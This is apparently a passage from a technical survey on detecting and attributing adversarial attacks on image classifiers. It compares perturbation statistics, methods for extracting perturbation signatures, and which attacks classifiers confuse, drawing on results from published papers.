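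Processing the input can still help a real network, which has limited training data and usually falls short of the best possible accuracy. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* uses a linear classifier on the output of SimCLR, an image encoder trained without labels. Trained on five pairs of clean and PGD-attacked photographs of house numbers, the classifier detected attacks with over 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, it can sort eight kinds of attack after training on 25 examples of each. The encoder puts the information already in the image into a form that a linear classifier can use, but it adds no information about the attack.

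A measured accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. Apart from sampling error, 80% accuracy implies that the distance is at least 0.6. An accuracy of 50% puts no useful bound on the distance, because a better classifier might succeed. Accuracy also depends on the mix of attacks. If 90% of the images come from attack A, a classifier that always answers "A" is right 90% of the time.

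### Size and the histogram of changes

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255, a common budget for FGSM and PGD, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, according to *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024). That is about ten times the average Carlini and Wagner reported for their attack on this dataset, and twice the average they reported for DeepFool. The victim models differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

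Perturbations of equal length can have very different effects. In the same paper, a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per value fell below 5% accuracy when the attacker could use any perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

To compare histograms regardless of perturbation size, one can divide the L2 length by √n times the largest change, where n is the number of values. This ratio is 1 if every value changes by the same amount, as in FGSM before clipping. It is 0.346 / (2 × 0.3), or 0.58, for Carlini-Wagner on the grey image, and would be about 0.27 for a CIFAR-10 perturbation whose values followed a bell curve. The ratio separates FGSM from a typical L2 attack at any budget, but not from GuidedRay or a universal perturbation built with L-infinity singular vectors, because all three change every value by the same amount.

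Attacks can also differ in where they change an image. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, notes that L2 attacks can appear to concentrate on the salient parts of an image. L-infinity attacks cannot do this to the same degree because the change to each pixel is capped. Both kinds of attack still ranked the study's networks by sensitivity in nearly the same order.

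### Sparsity

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. On the grey image, the smallest L1 perturbation that reaches the boundary is −(0.4, 0, 0, 0), which changes only the most influential pixel. Its L1 size is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the L2 minimum and 0.8 for the L-infinity minimum, both of which change all four pixels.

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, used an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, enough to change every value by one brightness level or to turn 12 values from black to white. L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. One such attack, SLIDE, from Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), changes only the values with the largest absolute gradient entries at each step. With the cutoff at the 99th percentile, a step changes about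 31 of the 3,072 values, while FGSM changes practically all of them. Later steps can pick other values, so the finished perturbation may be less sparse than a single step.

This difference mattered to Patil and colleagues, who needed perturbations to decide how much noise to add to each pixel. L-infinity perturbations were no use because they changed every pixel equally, and L1 perturbations worked badly because they changed so few pixels, so the researchers used L2 perturbations.

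Salt-and-pepper noise is also sparse, but it changes randomly chosen pixels, so an attack classifier would have to use the positions of the changed pixels as well as their number.

### Spatial frequency

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each wave has an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (its position). The transform is reversible, so it doesn't change the best possible accuracy in telling two attacks apart, but a classifier that uses only the amplitudes loses the information in the phases.

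The effect of a simple corruption on the spectrum follows from its definition, but researchers have to measure the effect of an optimised attack. Among the simple corruptions, Gaussian noise adds the same average energy at every frequency, blur weakens fine detail most, and contrast reduction weakens everything except the average brightness by the same proportion.

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and kept the images that fooled it. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. One version used the Fourier amplitudes of the image, and another used the Fourier phases of the network's hidden-layer responses to it.

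| Attack | Accuracy, image amplitudes | Accuracy, hidden-layer phases |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| BIM | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| PGD | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 58–59% | 86.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.7% | 86.8% |

The phases of the image itself were almost useless for detecting any of the five attacks, with detection rates between 50.5% and 52.8%. The hidden layers are computed from the same image, yet using them raised the accuracy for DeepFool to 86.1%, so the distance between DeepFool images and clean ones is at least 0.72. A real classifier can therefore fall far short of the best possible accuracy.

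These detectors compare each attack with clean images, but their accuracies also give a rough estimate of how separable the attacks are from one another. Twice the accuracy minus one gives a version of total variation distance limited to linear rules on the amplitudes, and this version also obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from clean images is about 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.09 for Carlini-Wagner, so the two attacks are at most 0.27 apart, and a linear rule could separate them with at most about 64% accuracy. By the same reasoning, a linear rule should separate FGSM from DeepFool with at least 89% accuracy. Both estimates assume that each trained detector was close to the best linear rule.

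Another of their results hints that the victim model's hidden layers could separate DeepFool from Carlini-Wagner better than this. A detector trained on Carlini-Wagner, using hidden-layer amplitudes, had an AUC of only 33.1% on DeepFool. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, so this detector tended to rate DeepFool images as cleaner than clean ones. This type of detector reached 77.7% on Carlini-Wagner itself. However, one trained on DeepFool reached 76.9% on Carlini-Wagner, so the two attacks must also have something in common.

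It is not clear that FGSM, BIM and PGD stand out because of their frequencies. They ran with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.66, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner looked for small L2 perturbations. The gap in the table may mostly reflect size. Results for separate bands of coefficients point the same way (figures are AUC):

| Band of coefficients | BIM | DeepFool |
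|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 53.8% | 50.3% |
| 8–16 | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| 16–24 | 98.5% | 62.6% |
| 24–32 | 59.0% | 50.7% |

Both attacks are easiest to detect in the same two bands, though BIM is much easier to detect than the other. Harder and colleagues may have misread the bands when they conclude that attacks are a mid-frequency phenomenon. Their formula numbers the coefficients in the standard order, in which frequency rises up to position 16 and then falls, because the second half mirrors the first. If the bands follow that order, the two middle ones contain the highest frequencies. That would also fit their observation that the spectra of FGSM, BIM and PGD images differ from those of the originals most visibly at high frequencies.

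A perturbation's frequencies depend heavily on the victim model. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that FGSM puts most of its energy at the frequencies to which the model is sensitive, and that these vary with the dataset and the architecture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) trained networks to rely on middle frequencies and found that PGD's perturbations moved there too. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that white-box attacks adapt to whichever band the model is sensitive to. Two gradient-based attacks on the same network should therefore have similar spectra, and a spectrum may reveal more about the victim model than about the attack.

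The measurement scale also affects which frequencies a perturbation seems to change most. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, on five networks. It measures the percentage change in each amplitude because photographs have far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. A change of 1 is 1% of an amplitude of 100 but 100% of an amplitude of 1, so on this scale a perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies would look like a high-frequency one. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) instead splits FGSM and PGD perturbations into eight frequency bands by repeatedly halving each band.

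### Variation from image to image

Apart from the effects of clipping, a universal perturbation has the same direction on every image, while an attack that computes a new perturbation for each image can produce many directions. An attack classifier can learn this difference from many attacked images, though it isn't visible in a single one.

Patil and colleagues measured how many directions such attacks use, and whether attacks under different norms use the same ones. For each CIFAR-10 image, they computed an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity perturbation. They took the singular vectors of all the L2 perturbations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the L2 perturbations lies along each. Then they measured the average squared projection of each type of perturbation onto every direction, and treated values below about a tenth of the maximum as small.

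On a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the L1 and L-infinity perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions and were not strongly concentrated in the same ones as the L2 perturbations. On a ResNet-18 trained for robustness with TRADES, which uses L-infinity perturbations during training, all three types fell mostly within the first 250 directions, about 8% of the total.

Patil and colleagues attribute this to curvature. Where the decision boundary curves sharply, the best L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations may reach quite different parts of it, and adversarial training is known to flatten the boundary. The result fits this explanation, but a comparison of two networks whose entire training differed is weak evidence for any single cause. The directions can also differ when the boundary is flat. In the four-pixel model, the boundary is perfectly flat, but the L2 minimum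 is still 30 degrees from both the L1 and L-infinity minima, which are 60 degrees apart.

Perturbations from two attacks can also differ within a shared subspace. Two random vectors in 250 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.06, so they are nearly perpendicular. Attacks on a hardened network may be harder to separate by direction, but an L1 perturbation can still be much sparser than an L-infinity one.

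### Perturbations under different norms

In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved on a toy task that images attacked with different types of perturbation form different distributions, so a classifier can distinguish them. Their defence, PROTECTOR, first identifies the perturbation type and then passes the image to a classifier trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against a combination of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. They also showed that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first stage and fooling the second.

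One differing statistic is enough to prove that two distributions differ, because no statistic can be easier to separate than the images themselves. A data model that Tramèr and Boneh use for a related question shows when such a statistic exists. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y most of the time, and d weak features each equal y·η plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, each weak feature is almost pure noise, but their sum has the same sign as y about 98% of the time.

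Suppose the victim model uses only that sum. An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum by 400. An L1 attacker can get the same effect by shifting a single feature by 400. Since the noise rarely exceeds 4, the size of the largest feature shows which attack was used, and the ceiling on accuracy in telling the two apart is practically 100%.

The outcome is different if the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature instead, which takes a change of only 2. Attacking an example of class −1 this way usually gives a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.02. The L-infinity attack produces the same combination from an example of class +1. Because the classes are equally common, the two attacks have identical output distributions, and the ceiling on accuracy in telling them apart is 50%. A defender with the original example could distinguish them,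 because the L1 attack changes one feature by 2 while the L-infinity attack changes 10,000 features by 0.04.

This coincidence also explains why, as Tramèr and Boneh proved, no classifier can have an average error below one half against these two types of perturbation. The same input would need opposite labels depending on which attack produced it.

A small change to the L-infinity attack makes the two attacks' outputs separable. If the attacker also moves the strong feature by 0.04, its value becomes 0.96 instead of exactly 1. Different norms therefore make separation possible without guaranteeing it, and the result of Maini and colleagues should not be generalized to every task and every pair of attacks.

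### Attacks under the same norm

A theorem about perturbation types doesn't apply to two attacks of the same type. FGSM and converged PGD give the same perturbation in the four-pixel model, so the distance between the two perturbations is zero there. PGD and UAP can produce completely different patterns under the same L-infinity budget. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack usually all run under L2, which removes one possible source of difference, but their outputs can still differ.

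Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a classifier could tell apart attacks on CIFAR-10, some of which shared both a norm and a budget. Their classifier, a vision transformer, chose among nine classes with 45.1% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. It confused a strong L-infinity version of DeepFool with PGD at the same budget of 8/255. A network trained on just those two attacks did not confuse them, so the two are separable and the confusion came from the nine-way classifier.

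The classifier also did badly on the weaker of two Carlini-Wagner settings, because unsuccessful runs had stopped early and left the image almost unchanged. The problem disappeared when those images were excluded. Failed attacks can also limit the accuracy that any classifier could reach. If two attacks fail on the same 20% of images and return the originals, a classifier can only guess which attack produced them, so the best possible accuracy is 90% even if it identifies every successful attack correctly.

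## Recovering the perturbation from the attacked image

A defender has only the attacked image, which is the sum of the original image and a much smaller perturbation. In the GoogLeNet tests described earlier, the average photograph's L2 norm was about 500 times that of DeepFool's perturbation and about 20 times that of FGSM's. Several groups have therefore tried to recover a *signature*, an estimate of the perturbation made from the attacked image alone. A signature cannot raise the maximum accuracy possible for an attack classifier, but it can help a real network get closer to that maximum.

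Most methods begin by estimating the original image. If x is the original, δ the perturbation, x′ = x + δ the attacked image and x̂ the estimate of the original, then:

signature = x′ − x̂ = δ + (x − x̂)

The signature is the perturbation plus the error in the estimate. An error of 1% of the image's length would be about five times as long as the average DeepFool perturbation, but a fifth as long as the average FGSM perturbation.

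In the four-pixel model, a crude estimate might replace every pixel with the average of all four. DeepFool turns the grey image into (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), whose average is 0.35, so the signature is (−0.15, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05). This is the true perturbation without its overall darkening. FGSM darkens every pixel equally, so its signature is zero, the same as for an unattacked grey image. If the original isn't plain, the signature also includes the original's own pattern. An unattacked image with pixels (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), for example, has the signature (+0.1, −0.1, 0, 0).

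### Filters and pixel pairs

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, process the attacked image with one of two tools from image forensics and train an attack classifier on the result, without estimating the original image.

The *Laplacian filter* replaces each pixel's value with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times the pixel's own value. This gives zero wherever brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, so the smooth parts of a photograph disappear. If FGSM changes each pixel in those parts by one brightness level, with randomly mixed signs, the filtered values are typically about 8.5 levels in magnitude. But the filter also picks up edges in the photograph, and a vertical edge where brightness jumps by 50 levels gives a value of 150.

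A *co-occurrence matrix* counts pairs of adjacent pixels. Entry (i, j) counts how often a pixel with value i has a pixel with value j to its right. Goebel and colleagues compute one matrix for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels, and give the classifier all six, stacked. In a flat patch at level 128, every pair is (128, 128). After FGSM with a step of one level, the pairs are (127, 127), (127, 129), (129, 127) and (129, 129). Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so most counts lie near the matrix's diagonal, and an attack spreads them out.

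The researchers attacked ImageNet images with FGSM and PGD, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as victim models. For training, the step size was one or three brightness levels, and PGD took 8 or 16 steps. Each combination of victim model, attack and settings was a separate class, which makes 13 classes with unattacked images included. The table shows how often the attack classifier recognised each attack on ResNet-50:

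| Attack on ResNet-50 | No preprocessing | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 level | 76.2% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| FGSM, 3 levels | 97.7% | 98.1% | 72.6% |
| PGD, 8 steps of 1 level | 95.3% | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| PGD, 8 steps of 3 levels | 99.9% | 73.3% | 93.4% |
| PGD, 16 steps of 1 level | 98.8% | 56.0% | 95.8% |
| PGD, 16 steps of 3 levels | 99.9% | 29.7% | 98.3% |

Without preprocessing, the weakest FGSM setting was the hardest to recognise, and PGD with the larger step was almost always recognisable. The pattern was similar for VGG-16, where the classifier labelled 24% of the images from the weakest FGSM setting as unattacked.

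Preprocessing lowered the average accuracy over the 13 classes from 92.8% to 83.5% with co-occurrence matrices and to 76.6% with the Laplacian filter. Many of the additional errors were about which model had been attacked, not which attack was used. With the Laplacian filter, for example, the classifier assigned 41% of the images in the last row to the same PGD setting on VGG-16. Preprocessing helped when the classifier only had to distinguish between unattacked images, FGSM and PGD. Accuracy then rose from 91.9% to 97.8% with co-occurrence matrices and to 96.1% with the Laplacian filter.

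Co-occurrence matrices probably make it hard to identify the victim model because they discard the position of each pixel pair. FGSM with a given step changes pixels by the same amount on both networks, and only the arrangement of the changes differs. The Laplacian's poor results are harder to explain. Apart from effects at the image border, the filter removes only the average brightness of each channel, so its output must still contain nearly all the information about the victim model, which the trained network evidently failed to use.

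Goebel and colleagues also estimated the attack's settings, including intermediate values that were not in the classifier's training data. The number of PGD steps was 8, 12 or 16, and the best estimates of it had a root-mean-square error of 3.42. Always guessing 12 would give an error of 3.27 if the three values were equally common, so these estimates were no better than a constant guess. Estimates of step size were better, with errors of 0.47 to 0.68 levels, compared with 0.82 for always guessing two.

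### The residue of JPEG compression

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, use ordinary JPEG compression to estimate the original image:

1. Convert the attacked image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Rewrite each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns.
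3. Divide the strength of each pattern by a set step and round to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine detail.
4. Rebuild the image from the rounded strengths and subtract it from the attacked image.

Suppose JPEG's rounding step for some fine pattern is 20, the photograph contains the pattern at strength 2, and the attack adds 5. The total of 7 rounds to zero, so the rebuilt image lacks the pattern and the signature contains all 7, of which 5 comes from the attack. If the photograph has the pattern at strength 28, the total of 33 rounds to 40, and the signature contains −7, which has the opposite sign to what the attack added. JPEG therefore recovers the perturbation best where the photograph has little fine detail of its own.

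Their other method, *compressed sensing*, keeps a random subset of the pixels and looks for a few wave patterns that reproduce them. It then fills in the whole image from those patterns and subtracts the result from the attacked image.

They tested both methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the victim model. FGSM, PGD under L-infinity, PGD under L2 and the Square Attack each ran with four budgets. A universal patch, which confines its change to one area of the image, brought the number of classes to 17. The researchers kept only successful attacks, and trained four copies of a second ResNet-50 on each kind of input:

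| Input to the attack classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| JPEG residue, quality 75 | 85.05% |
| JPEG residue, quality 25 | 84.5% |
| Compressed-sensing residue | 55.4% |
| Attacked image | 54.8% |

The JPEG quality setting made little difference, although the rounding steps are usually about four times as large at quality 25 as at quality 75. Compressed sensing was hardly better than no extraction, perhaps because a random subset of pixels gives a poor estimate of the photograph's fine detail.

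The result for attacked images is less certain than the others. The accuracies of the four copies had a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points, against less than 2 for every other input. Goebel and colleagues got 92.8% from attacked images, but they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, used fewer kinds of attack, and had mostly stronger perturbations. Nicholson and Emanuele started from random weights. Some of the gap between the attacked image and the JPEG residue may therefore come from difficulties in training.

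Most of the errors with JPEG residues involved small budgets, and PGD under L2, with budgets from 0.25 to 2, was the hardest attack. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 length of 0.25 is an average change of about 0.16 brightness levels per value. FGSM at its smallest budget changes every value by a whole level, which gives an L2 length of about 1.5. L2 attacks may therefore be difficult as much because their perturbations are small as because of the norm they use.

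Nicholson and Emanuele then added four more L2 budgets, from 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy fell only to 97.2% with the true perturbation, but to 72.1% with the JPEG residue. The new perturbations were smaller than most of the old ones and close to one another in size. If all classes were equally common and accuracy on the original 17 classes had not changed, the classifier would have recognised the four new classes about 17% of the time. The near-perfect results with true perturbations show that the information needed to tell the classes apart was present before extraction.

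A classifier might succeed by measuring how much an attack degrades an image. The researchers plotted two measures of image quality against each other and found no obvious clusters by attack, though they did not consider this conclusive. Perturbation size must have helped somewhat, because the mean squared error of an FGSM image is close to ε². Since 16 of the 17 classes are partly defined by their budget, size is a fair way to tell them apart, but the 99.4% result therefore measures how well the classifier recognises budgets as well as attacks.

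Alternatively, each attack might favour certain wrong labels, and the classifier might have learned to recognise these. Nicholson and Emanuele compared the labels produced by PGD and the Square Attack under L-infinity and found similar distributions at every budget. For example, pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, most often received the same wrong label under both attacks. The classifier is therefore unlikely to have used this shortcut to tell these two attacks apart. They did not test an attacker who knows about the extraction step and adapts the perturbation to it.

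### Training a network to reconstruct the original

A neural network trained on pairs of clean and attacked images can learn to estimate the original from the attacked version. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary denoiser to minimise pixel error, but the victim model gave the denoised image the same label as the original only 42.8% of the time. A denoiser with a small average error can still leave in place the part of the perturbation that changes the label, or introduce a similar change.

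They therefore added two requirements based on a classifier's predictions: the denoised image should get the same prediction as the original, and the original plus the estimated perturbation should get the same prediction as the attacked image. They aimed to recover the perturbation and learn what the attacker intended, without naming the attack.

REDRL, from Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, does name the attack. A reconstruction network turns the attacked image into an estimate of the original, and subtracting this estimate gives the signature. The reconstruction network has no direct connection from input to output, because such a connection could copy the perturbation into the estimate. A ResNet-18 then receives the signature together with the attacked image, and chooses among five attacks and "clean".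 Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The pixel loss is the L1 distance between the reconstruction and the original (weight 0.01).
- The feature loss is the L2 distance between their activations in a hidden layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet (weight 0.1).
- The label loss is the cross-entropy of an image classifier on the reconstruction, with the label it gives the original as the correct answer (weight 1).
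- The attack loss is the cross-entropy of the attack classifier (weight 1).

The reconstruction network is also trained on the attack loss, so the signature can differ from the true perturbation if that makes the attack easier to recognise. The low weight on pixel error does little to prevent this.

Souri and colleagues attacked four victim models on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The next table gives the accuracy for each attack. The classifiers in the "true" and "estimate" columns received the attacked image along with the true or estimated perturbation.

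| Class | CIFAR-10, image only | CIFAR-10, estimate | CIFAR-10, true | Tiny ImageNet, image only | Tiny ImageNet, estimate | Tiny ImageNet, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 53.2% | 75.3% | 64.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 73.4% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 28.0% | 66.3% | 96.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 33.4% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 24.2% | 57.7% | 92.7% |
| PGD | 73.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
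| Patch | 58.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Clean | 12.0% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Total | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimate was as useful overall as the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet it closed most of the gap, but accuracy for the two Carlini-Wagner attacks was still 30 and 35 points lower than with the true perturbation. The L2 attack could probably have found smaller perturbations, since Souri and colleagues set its constant c to 100 or 1,000, and a large c tends to make the perturbation larger.

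DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet is the odd case, because the classifier did better with the estimate than with the true perturbation. REDRL computes its estimate from the attacked image, which the classifier given the true perturbation also received, so the best possible classifier with the true perturbation could not do worse overall. It could still do worse on one attack if it did better on others. That seems to have happened here, since the true perturbation gave much better results for both Carlini-Wagner attacks.

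Souri and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Tiny ImageNet to the image classifiers, which were only 65–68% accurate on clean images, compared with 94–96% on CIFAR-10. A poor classifier makes the label loss less informative. But their ablation counts against this explanation. Without the feature and label losses, total accuracy was 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet, and adding both losses left this 8.7-point gap unchanged. They also mention that Tiny ImageNet has more varied images, which are harder to reconstruct, and this fits the results better.

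An attack can be recognised even when its perturbation isn't reconstructed accurately. On Tiny ImageNet, PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 65.1% to 0.3%, and the reconstruction network raised it only to 37.8%. DeepFool reduced accuracy to 11.5%, and the network raised it to 51.3%. Yet the attack classifier recognised PGD 99.9% of the time and DeepFool only 75.3%.

### Perturbation size and recovery

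In all three sets of experiments, small perturbations were hard to recognise from the attacked image. But the attacks differed in other ways, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of size. A related study ran the same attacks at several strengths, which provides a cleaner comparison.

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict properties of the victim model, such as its activation function, from an attacked image. A denoising network first estimates the perturbation. They train it first on true perturbations, then jointly with the network that predicts the properties. The table shows the results for ResNet9 victim models on CIFAR-10. Each property has three possible values, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

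| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 4/255 | 60.1% | 85.3% | 96.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 90.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.25 | 36.8% | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| PGD, L2 budget 1 | 71.7% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 1 | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |

Accuracy with the true perturbation barely depends on its size, so a weak perturbation contains about as much usable information as a strong one. Extraction, however, loses more of the weak perturbation's information. Carlini-Wagner's perturbations had an average length of about 0.33, and its results are close to those for PGD with a budget of 0.25, which suggests that size matters more here than the choice between these two attacks.

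Extraction can also fail almost completely. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet18 victim models, the estimated perturbation for PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 gave 35.7% accuracy, barely above guessing, while the true perturbation gave 99.7%. With a budget of 1, the estimate gave 88.8%.

Better extraction would hardly help with the Square Attack, because even its true perturbations gave only about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used to infer the victim model's properties. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the attack's random search, which depends less on those properties than a gradient does. Nicholson and Emanuele could still recognise the attack from its true perturbations, even though these perturbations reveal little about the victim model.

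These accuracies were measured on victim models and attacks that were already standard by about 2020, and are best read as early results. No later extraction method seems to have improved on them for the same attacks and images.

### Later extraction methods

The perturbation estimator that Yao and colleagues published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025 is among the most recent learned methods, but nobody has reported how well it would identify attacks. Ambati and colleagues' attack classifier has its own learned extractor, GLOF.

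*基于多质量因子压缩误差的对抗样本攻击方法识别*, a Chinese-language paper, extends the JPEG idea by compressing each image at several quality settings and training an attention network on the errors. The network identified the attack more than 91% of the time. Nicholson and Emanuele reported 85.05%, but the two datasets contain different attacks, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the methods.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, returns to fixed filters, using a high-order relative of the Laplacian method that needs no training. On one test photograph, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the filter's output was 4.1 to 5.0 times the clean value for FGSM and 1.9 to 2.2 times for PGD. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed the output by less than 1%. The detector flags attacked images but does not identify the attack used, and an attacker who can find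 an effective smooth perturbation would probably evade it.

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) infers an attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims from observed attacks. The method assumes the original inputs are known, so it starts from the exact perturbation and does not need to estimate it.

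## Which attacks are mistaken for which

An attack classifier tends to make most of its mistakes by confusing attacks within a few groups. A *confusion matrix* records these mistakes, with a row for each true attack and a column for each predicted attack. The entry in row "DeepFool" and column "Carlini-Wagner" is the share of DeepFool images that the classifier labels as Carlini-Wagner. Each diagonal entry is the share of an attack's images that the classifier labels correctly.

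### FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), Dotter, Xie and colleagues ran these three attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 as victim models. For each attack, they chose the settings that fooled the model most often with the least visible change. They gave the attacked images to their attack classifier, a small convolutional network, without trying to extract the perturbations. There were equal numbers of images from each attack, so random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

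The table shows how often the classifier recognised each attack. The norm in the first column applies only to DeepFool and FGSM, since Carlini-Wagner always used L2.

| Dataset and norm | Victim model | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | AlexNet | 62% | 48% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | VGG16 | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | ResNet50 | 57% | 78% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | AlexNet | 48% | 38% | 87% |
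| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | VGG16 | 60% | 10% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ResNet50 | 16% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, L2 | AlexNet | 93% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST, L2 | VGG16 | 91% | 80% | 63% |
| MNIST, L2 | ResNet50 | 99% | 65% | 56% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | All three | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

On CIFAR-10 under L2, FGSM is almost always recognisable, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are hard to tell apart. Their individual scores mean little, because a classifier that can't distinguish them can still score well on DeepFool by labelling most examples of both attacks "DeepFool", which lowers its score on Carlini-Wagner. This probably happened with VGG16. The average of the two scores is more informative. It is about 55%, 57% and 68% for the three victim models, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two attacks.

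The classifier's average accuracy fell to between 35% and 46% when DeepFool used the L-infinity norm, even though this change should have made DeepFool easier to distinguish from Carlini-Wagner. Since this is below the 50% expected from guessing between two attacks, the classifier probably labelled many of these images as FGSM. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it could distinguish the L2 and L-infinity versions of DeepFool only 60% of the time.

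These results don't prove that the two attacks look alike, because REDRL, the method of Souri and colleagues described above, nearly always recognised both on CIFAR-10 when it used an estimate of the perturbation.

The order under L2 reverses on MNIST, where Carlini-Wagner is the easiest to recognise and FGSM the hardest. Dotter and colleagues leave the difference between the datasets to future work, but perturbation size may explain part of it. Their L2 budgets for FGSM were 1, 2 and 5. Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on MNIST, so FGSM's would tend to be longer than DeepFool's on CIFAR-10 but similar in length on MNIST. Size does not explain why Carlini-Wagner is so easy to recognise on MNIST, but the attack's change of variable might, because it makes black pixels change slowly and most of a digit image is black.

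The researchers tried to check whether their classifier was only measuring the size of the perturbation. They sorted the attacked images into ranges of perturbation size to compare attacks at the same scale, but the attacks were too unevenly represented within each range for them to draw a conclusion.

Some indirect evidence comes from a test in which the classifier had to identify whether DeepFool had run with an overshoot of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. An overshoot of 1 roughly doubles the perturbation, yet accuracy for the L2 version on CIFAR-10 was 32–33%, no better than guessing. So the classifier apparently made no use of even a twofold difference in size.

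The classifier may also have trained badly. Its accuracy at telling apart FGSM's L-infinity budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 was 67–70% on CIFAR-10 but only 32% on MNIST. Dotter and colleagues suggest that it failed because only the magnitude varied, but magnitude should be trivial to read on MNIST, where the digits have plain black backgrounds and the brightest background pixel would normally reveal the budget. The classifier's failures are therefore weak evidence that two kinds of image are inseparable.

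### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet

Ambati and colleagues ran a much larger test. They split ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into training and test sets, and ran their 13 attacks against ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3. They made 4,000 training images and 800 test images for each pairing of attack and model, for a total of 187,200 images across all pairings. The budgets ranged from 1 to 16 brightness levels for L-infinity attacks and from 1 to 10 for L2 attacks.

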